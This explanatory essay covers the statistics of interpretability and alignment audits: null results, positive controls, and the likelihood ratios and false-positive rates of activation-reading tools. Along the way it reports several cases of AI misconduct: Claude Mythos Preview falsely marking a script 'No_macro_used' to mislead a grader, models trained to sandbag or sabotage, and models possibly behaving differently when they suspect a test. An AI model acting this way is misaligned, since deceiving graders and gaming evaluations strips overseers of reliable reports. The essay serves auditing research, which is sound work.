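A search with no abstention rule can still come back empty if researchers retest its best candidates on new cases. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* describes one such search, for the part of a language model that makes it defer to experts. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, 398 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. On a question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages without the hint, but switched to trade routes when told the professor favored them.

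The model chose the professor's answer on 112 questions. On 48 of these it had answered the plain version correctly, so the hint plausibly caused the change. The search began with these 48 cases and 136 controls, in which the answer had stayed the same.

### Seven tests and one positive result

In each test, the researchers copied activations from the plain run into the hinted run and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the professor's. The usual patching score $R$ was the share of the gap between the hinted and plain margins that the patch closed, clipped to the range 0 to 1. A site that carries the hint's influence should restore more of the margin in changed cases than in controls. The contrast is the difference between the average $R$ in changed cases and the average in controls.

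The early tests used matched controls and checked whether the effect depended on the answer's position or on where in the output the researchers measured it. Another test used separate cases to choose candidate layers, but still picked the best layer and position within each case. A scan then covered six layers and the last 24 token positions, using 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls. The last two tests patched the scan's selected sites together, and used some of the changed cases to choose sites and the rest to test them.

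Only the scan gave a positive contrast, and both follow-up tests gave negative ones. The scan had 6 × 24 = 144 sites to choose from, so its best result would probably look good by chance. Even if no site mattered, the top site would score about 2.6 standard errors too high if the errors were independent, as with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Neighboring positions carry similar signals, so the true inflation is somewhat smaller.

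A negative contrast does not show that the patch did less in the changed cases. In this invented example, it moves the margin four times as far in the changed case, but the control gets the higher score:

| Case | Plain margin | Hinted margin | Patched margin | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Control | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |

The hint barely affected the control, so a small movement counts as full restoration. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that susceptibility to authority may be distributed and depend on context, or that their methods may be too limited to find the mechanism.

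The scan's coverage partly supports the second reading. The model reads the hint before the question, but the scan examined only the last positions after the model's written reasoning, when the model may already have settled on an answer. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a similar error with layers, where measuring after the model has committed to a decision gives a misleading account of what the decision depends on.

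### How often a search would miss

If a tool finds a planted mechanism 30% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it returns nothing in 70% of searches where the mechanism is present and 95% of searches where it is absent, so empty results are common either way.

Running more tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Seven independent tests with 30% power would all miss a real effect only about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). But tests that use the same cases and the same kind of patch may miss the same effects, and then all seven could miss nearly 70% of the time.

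The sample size gives a rough idea of what the authority scan could detect. Suppose the restoration scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the two groups are independent. The standard error of the contrast is then 0.4 × √(2/33), or about 0.098. For 80% power at the 5% level, the smallest detectable contrast is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.098 \approx 0.28 .$$

A Bonferroni correction for all 144 sites replaces 1.96 with 3.58 and raises this to 0.44. If ten sites shared the mechanism equally and each had a contrast of 0.10, a test of one site chosen in advance would detect it about 17% of the time, and the corrected scan would detect any given site about 0.5% of the time. A compact site with a modest effect would be almost as easy to miss, so the empty result is consistent with either a mechanism spread across many sites or a compact one with a modest effect.

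*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. The paper measured the method's statistical power by planting effects of known size. In two simulations, the method detected an effect of 1.5 on the paper's scale in 86% and 78% of trials, and an effect of 3 in every trial. It was unreliable below about 1, so the paper recommends reporting this detection floor with any null result.

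The same study shows why a low false-positive rate is not enough. The method needs a surface feature of the text to build its baseline. When the researchers used a poorer feature, power fell from 0.825 to 0.45, but the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%. An auditor who checked only for false positives would not have noticed that the tool missed more than half of the planted effects.

### Separating the two readings

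Before choosing between the readings of the authority study, researchers would have to show that the seven tests can find a compact site in this model. They could fine-tune a single layer of a copy so that a meaningless word changes the copy's answer. Patching that layer's output should then restore the original answer. If the tests missed this planted site, their failure on the professor's hint would be almost no evidence about the model. Researchers could also plant the effect across many layers of a second copy to see what the tests return for a distributed mechanism.

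An empty result is informative only if the analysis can recover a planted effect about as strong as the one under investigation. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analyzing DNA and RNA sequences, includes a control of this kind, which simulates labels from five real features and checks whether the analysis recovers those features.

If the tests passed, further experiments could give different results under the two readings:

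| Experiment | Distributed mechanism | Compact site that the tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch larger and larger groups of sites | Restoration rises gradually | Restoration jumps when a group includes the site |
| Use many more cases | Many sites show small contrasts | A few sites stand out |
| Search other layers and earlier tokens | Still no site stands out | The site may appear |

### A method that missed a known circuit

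*What Would Falsify It?* tried its search method on an easier problem first. The study examines whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on the hint that led to it. One of its methods ranks 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B by their effect, keeps the top 24, and compares them with random sets of 24 matched by layer and component type.

The positive control was the effect of a hint on the answer, measured on 35 questions with a different kind of hint. The top 24 components recovered 91% of that effect, 2.85 times as much as the matched random sets. The random sets must have recovered about 32%, although they contained only 5% of the components. Without the matched control, a researcher might have compared 91% with 5% and concluded that the effect was far more concentrated than it was.

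For the explanation, the top components did 2.42 times as well as random ones on one set of questions. Before checking this on an independent set, the researchers set two power thresholds. The effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, and the top components had to do at least twice as well as random ones. The results were 0.57 and 1.85, so the method failed both. A low ratio could mean that the circuit is diffuse or that the measurement is too coarse to reveal it.

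They then returned to the positive control and changed only how they scored the output, from a single position to the whole sequence. The ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect. Full-sequence attribution had failed to localize a known circuit. If they had used only that score, they could have mistaken the circuit for a distributed one.

An empty result without a positive control is therefore weak evidence about the model. This control is also limited, because the researchers had found the circuit with the same procedure and a different score, so they knew less about it than they would about one they had planted.

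Another of the study's methods produced a more informative negative result. The researchers copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run. At first this moved the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint, but activations from a run with a different hint moved it almost as much, by 0.189. The researchers traced the effect to misaligned token positions. After they replaced the hint with a neutral phrase of equal length, the part of the effect that depended on the hint was −0.0009, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.011. Any remaining effect of this kind is therefore probably at most about 2% of the hint's natural effect. The plain prompts in the authority study also lack the hint sentence, so misalignment could have weakened its patches.

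### Controls at the place of the search

A tool that works at one token position can fail at another. Reblitz-Richardson tested a tool that measures how much of a direction's length lies in the space spanned by three "moral" directions extracted from a model's activations. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply, held-out moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). The tool could not detect a moral direction there, so a low score for another direction would not show that it is unrelated to morality.

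He attributes the failure to how few ways the activations vary at that token. The participation ratio estimates the effective number of dimensions from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal axes:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and near 1 when one variance dominates. At this token it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(3/14.7), or 45%, of its length in any three-dimensional subspace, which leaves little room for a real moral direction to score higher.

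*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also shows how the meaning of a negative result depends on the test's statistical power. The researchers labeled sparse autoencoder features with the words they were most associated with, then removed each feature to see whether predictions of those words suffered most. The test supported the labels of 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The other 55% may have the wrong labels, or the test may have missed their effects. If the test detects only 60% of real effects, about 75% of the labels would be correct.

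A positive control can also show that an estimator could have given a different answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how steeply a model's loss, a measure of error, grows along a direction. For an ordinary direction, loss grows with the square of the distance. The researchers planted one direction with an exponent of 2 and another with an exponent of 4, and the estimator returned 2.00 and 4.00. It later returned 2 for every direction they studied, but the planted directions had already shown that it doesn't always return 2.

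### Graphs that mark some of their gaps

Some tools report where part of an explanation is missing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace a model's output on one prompt back through labeled features. These features come from a replacement for the model's MLP layers that imperfectly reproduces the layers' outputs. The graph represents each missing piece as an error node, which feeds other nodes but has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace it back any further.

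In one representative graph for an 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39% started at error nodes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not find the source of the refusal.

Error nodes don't mark every gap, because the method holds attention patterns fixed and does not explain them. For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognized that 1945 was correct. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a graph with few error nodes is complete.

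*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes. This success rate is subjective, and it does not measure power because nobody knew the true mechanisms.

They also found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or the features may not capture every planned word. If the tool makes no false finds,

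$$\text{share of poems with a find} = \text{share with planning} \times \text{power}.$$

If a tool finds planning in half of a model's poems, it could be that the model plans every poem and the tool detects planning half the time, or that the model plans only half of them and the tool misses none. Lindsey and colleagues caution that using these methods and finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

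### What a negative report should contain

A usable negative report gives readers enough detail to judge what the search could have missed. For the authority scan and its follow-up tests, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the researchers searched | Six layers and the last 24 token positions of DeepSeek-14B, in 33 changed cases and 33 controls |
| Smallest detectable effect | A contrast of about 0.28 for one site, or 0.44 after correction, if the standard deviation is 0.4 |
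| Controls | Matched unchanged cases and a test on held-out cases, but no planted mechanism |
| Remaining readings | A distributed mechanism, a site outside the search, a site too weak to detect, or misaligned patches |

After a search, researchers can also report how large an effect their data still allow. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this by turning the equivalence test around. Instead of choosing a margin and testing whether the effect falls inside it, the researchers report the smallest margin that would pass:

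$$\delta = \hat{\theta} - 0.5 + z\,\text{SE},$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is a detection score for which 0.5 is chance, SE is its standard error, and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% test. A score of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.004 gives a margin of about 0.017. For the 144 equal heads in GPT-2 small, the same approach gives the statement that no single head carries more than about 3.7% of the effect.

The wording of a null result should match the evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* permits only the words "not established" after a failed test. It lists possibilities its tests left open, including a nonlinear encoding and components outside the tested set. It also reports that power for one model, Qwen3-8B, was 0.86 instead of the planned 0.90 because only 389 of the required 429 questions were available. An auditor can make the stronger claim that no site above a certain size exists in the layers searched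 only if the same search reliably found planted sites of that size there.

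## How an auditor should weigh a tool that always has an answer

A search can produce a negative report only if the tool can return one. Several tools that companies now use to audit language models return a description or a list of concepts for any activation they receive. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether three of these tools help a reader predict a model's behavior, and found no benefit from any of them (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

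### Three tools that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the target model on some text, copies an activation $v$ from one layer, and inserts it into the oracle's prompt at a placeholder token. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation there, the program replaces it with

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

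and the oracle then answers a question such as whether the text is positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples and tried them on models that hide a secret word. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They acknowledge that the oracles never learned to express uncertainty and often answer when their confidence is low.

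A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training minimizes the average error

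$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2 ,$$

so it rewards descriptions from which $R$ can rebuild the activation. The descriptions include false claims about the input at a substantial rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which returned the 15 most active features at each token, along with their ready-made descriptions. Heap and colleagues found that such descriptions can score almost as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

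A top-15 list has 15 entries whatever the activation contains. The other two tools could in principle write that an activation holds nothing of interest, but nothing in their training encourages this. Both also rescale the activation to a standard length, much as heat-map software divides by the brightest pixel, so their input is the same whether the activation was weak or strong.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

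The test cases came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
3. Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
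4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

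Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. They dropped claims that failed when they repeated the edit, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A reader, which was also an AI model, saw one transcript and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A reader with a tool could call it up to five times before answering. It could read Gemma's activations but not change anything, because editing the prompt would have revealed the answer. The table shows the probability that a reader rated a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

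| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings.

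The study behind this null result could have missed a very small benefit, but probably not a large one, because a related comparison on a similar number of claims had a margin of error of about 0.02. The readers' predictions could also have been more accurate. On the full set of claims about Qwen3-8B, before any quality filtering, a copy of Qwen trained to predict its own behavior scored 0.015 higher than Opus did from the transcript.

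### Helpful and misleading readings

The tools did change the readers' answers. In an early run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the reader concluded that the added phrase would have no effect. It lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction.

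The same reasoning failed in another case. Gemma had to write a script introduction for a headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected", and it invented a story about secret charity work. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity work. But the description at the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the reader lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20.

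False content misled the reader too. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the reader wrongly decided that changing the default would not matter. Without the autoencoder, the reader had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

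Karvonen and colleagues looked for descriptions that stated the cause outright. They found one for 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior. The lack of any mention of a cause is therefore almost no evidence that the cause is absent. Yet when the autoencoder changed Opus's answer, the change was toward "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behavior.

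### What the researchers say about system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes about the testing of new models. In a post on Anthropic's site, Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a proxy for that use. Anyone can check the answers to the test's questions by running the edit, whereas system cards usually apply the tools where nobody can check. The behavior in system cards is also more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a model may represent it more distinctly than it represents a coding mistake.

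System cards often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it thought a way around its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a belief is reassuring only if the model would not have used the workaround without it, which is a causal claim. They would treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and ideally confirm them with an experiment. They add that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with a reader who saw only the transcript.

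An example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows why that comparison matters. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. But someone reading the script carefully might notice the false line and suspect the same thing without any tool.

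A forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* includes a comment by one of the researchers, apparently Samuel Marks, who calls the test fair and says the result lowered his view of the tools' reliability. But he expects the tools to be most useful where behavior alone cannot settle the question. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, and researchers can hardly stage a convincing opportunity to kill someone to find out. A model's answers might also have flaws too subtle for people to notice. In CHIVE, by contrast, editing the prompt always settles the question. This is a good argument that an accurate tool would be valuable in those settings, but not evidence that the present tools are accurate there.

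The tools had done better in earlier auditing games, in which researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and ask auditors to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such narrow training leaves traces that stand out because they have nothing to do with the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already. The detection rate for planted behaviors may therefore be higher than the rate for natural ones.

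### What a report does to the odds

Let $M$ mean that the mechanism exists and $R$ that the tool reports it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(M \mid R) = \frac{\Pr(R \mid M)\Pr(M)}{\Pr(R)}, \qquad \Pr(\text{not } M \mid R) = \frac{\Pr(R \mid \text{not } M)\Pr(\text{not } M)}{\Pr(R)} .$$

Dividing one by the other cancels $\Pr(R)$ and gives the same rule as for a successful edit. A report multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio,

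$$\frac{\Pr(R \mid M)}{\Pr(R \mid \text{not } M)} ,$$

which is the tool's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. A tool that always reports a mechanism has a ratio of 1/1, so its report leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden mechanism, or odds of 1:9. If the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, a positive report multiplies the odds by 3, to 3:9, or a 25% chance. If the false-positive rate is 5%, a positive report multiplies the odds by 18, to 18:9, or a 67% chance. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 such models, 100 of which have the mechanism.

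| False-positive rate | Correct reports | False reports | Probability after a report | Probability after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Always reports | 100 | 900 | 10% | Never happens |

A tool with many false alarms can still be useful for clearing models. At the 30% false-positive rate, 640 models get no report, and only 10 of them have the mechanism. This depends on the tool's sensitivity, though. If sensitivity were 30% instead of 90%, getting no report from the tool with a 5% false-positive rate would lower the probability that a model has the mechanism only from 10% to 7.6%.

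Karvonen and colleagues found a case where the ratio was almost exactly 1. Qwen3-8B judged personal disputes after the user had stated an opinion, and then had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. The verdict would have changed in 150 cases and stayed the same in another 150, and Qwen said yes in essentially all of them. After training on CHIVE's experiments, it said yes in 82% of the first group and 9% of the second. That raised the ratio to about 9, which means a yes would raise a probability of 10% to 50%.

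A tool that sometimes answers no can still have a likelihood ratio of 1. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which Qwen3 32B worked on math problems, some of which left out necessary information. An oracle read the activations on 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", and was asked whether information was missing. It answered yes for 59% of the phrases when nothing was missing. When the same phrases came from a problem with missing information, its answer changed for only one of them. The likelihood ratio was therefore between 0.97 and 1.03, even though the oracle answered no about 40% of the time.

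The ratio should also account for what the auditor already knows. In the CHIVE test, a judge found at least one hint of the claimed cause in the autoencoder's descriptions for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On its own, a hint therefore has a ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 15%. But the hints mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to Opus's estimates improved its score by only 0.001. An auditor who has read the transcript should give such a hint very little weight.

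A site can be worth testing even when the tool's report gives no evidence that the mechanism exists. Suppose a tool always names one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and names the right one half the time when there is one. If there is a 10% chance that a single responsible head exists, the named head has a 5% chance of being it, compared with about 0.07% for a head picked at random. The auditor should test the named head first, but still assume a 90% chance that no single head is responsible.

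### Counting false accusations on clean models

An auditor can estimate the false-positive rate by running the whole audit on clean models, which are known to lack the mechanism. This extends the comparison with random networks to models that work normally, including the person or agent who interprets the tool's output. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false report in $n$ independent clean models is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

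$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

If a tool makes no false reports on 20 clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-report rate is 14%. With that bound and a sensitivity of 90%, an auditor can say only that a report raises a probability of 10% to at least about 42%. Raising that minimum to 67% would require a bound of 5%, which takes 59 clean models without a false report. Running 59 prompts on one clean model would not be enough, because that model's peculiarities would affect every result.

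Few auditing studies can supply such a figure. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for testing auditors, but each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, so an auditor who said that every model was hiding something would always be right. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent uncovered a planted hidden goal in 42% of attempts. This is the agent's sensitivity, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often the agent would report a hidden goal in a model without one.

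*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a team of auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers from transcripts, prompts and probes. The auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly.

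Those models were unusually hard to recognize as benign. The first team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which produced false positives in the probes. Three false accusations out of three are compatible with a true false-accusation rate as low as 37%. But the experiment shows that auditors can accuse benign models even after long study.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got better results with easier targets. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher who studied the models' behavior, not their activations, classified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher accused neither benign model, but with only two of them, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 78%.

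The choice of clean models also affected the result. The automated part of that audit, used alone, flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the clean models misbehaved fairly often too. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less, the automated scores would have distinguished all three from it. A clean model that is much better behaved than the audited one makes a tool look better at detecting sabotage than it is. The best comparison is a model with similar training and similar harmless quirks.

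### Turning open-ended answers into a test

If a tool always writes something, an auditor can still get a usable "no" from it by deciding in advance which statements count as a report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They ran the autoencoder on 50 random tokens of each response. A grader then checked every description for signs of that suspicion, and a single sign was enough to flag the transcript.

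The researchers used 50 ordinary transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant as clean cases. The procedure flagged 2 of them, both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The flag rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model had never voiced any suspicion. But with only 50 clean transcripts, the true floor could be as high as 12%, so a rate just above 5% could still be noise.

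Checking 50 tokens also creates more chances for error. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, and the errors were independent, about 40% of clean transcripts would contain at least one false flag. A floor of 4% implies an error rate below one description in 1,000. The method can also miss suspicion. On a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

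The researchers also checked one reading with a random control. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They edited the autoencoder's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the change into a direction, and added it to the activations. This produced odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The comparison is good evidence that the edited description captured something the model used, although the behavior changed with small details of the prompt.

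An auditor using an activation oracle needs a measure of confidence in its answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures on models that hide one of 20 secret words. Asking the oracle for its confidence was useless. In one pair of samples, it gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one in the same pair. An auditor could let the oracle abstain by ignoring any answer below a chosen level of agreement.

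If the auditor can list the possible words, the oracle can score each one, which proved even more accurate. But this method always picks a word from the list, and every model in the study had a secret, so the oracle's confidence indicates which word a model is hiding, assuming it is hiding one. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is a secret would also have to run the oracle on ordinary models to see how confident it becomes about words they aren't hiding.

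### Exploration and evidence

Some researchers want these tools to answer every time. Auditors may not have a precise question at the start of an audit, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value their autoencoder because it suggests ideas. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. A tool that abstained whenever it was unsure might not have provided that lead.

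False leads matter little if they are cheap to reject. A full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars, so an auditor can afford to check many wrong suggestions for each right one. The auditor still has to correct for the number of leads tested. The test must also be able to reject a false lead, which rules out using an edit that works equally well at random sites.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need the tools even for ideas. They described four behaviors from the autoencoder study, including the Russian replies, to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In at least 6 of 10 attempts for each behavior, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the autoencoder had revealed. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have chosen details that pointed toward them. Four published cases are also too few to show what the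 tools contribute in a typical audit.

If an auditor cites a description as a reason to release or withhold a model, and nobody can test that description independently, only a low false-positive rate protects the decision from a false report. That is why auditors need tools that can report finding nothing. The most important example is a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful for detecting this, but it is also where cases with a known answer are hardest to obtain. The ordinary transcripts in the autoencoder study are a reasonable substitute for such cases, and an auditor could easily collect several hundred like them.

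The same tool can serve both purposes if the auditor records which findings have passed an independent test. The conclusion about the Russian replies rests on the faulty training data, so it would stand without the descriptions that led to it. The claim that Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader depends much more on the descriptions. An auditor who repeats that claim should also report how often the autoencoder describes an intent to deceive in scripts that were written to contain no such intent.
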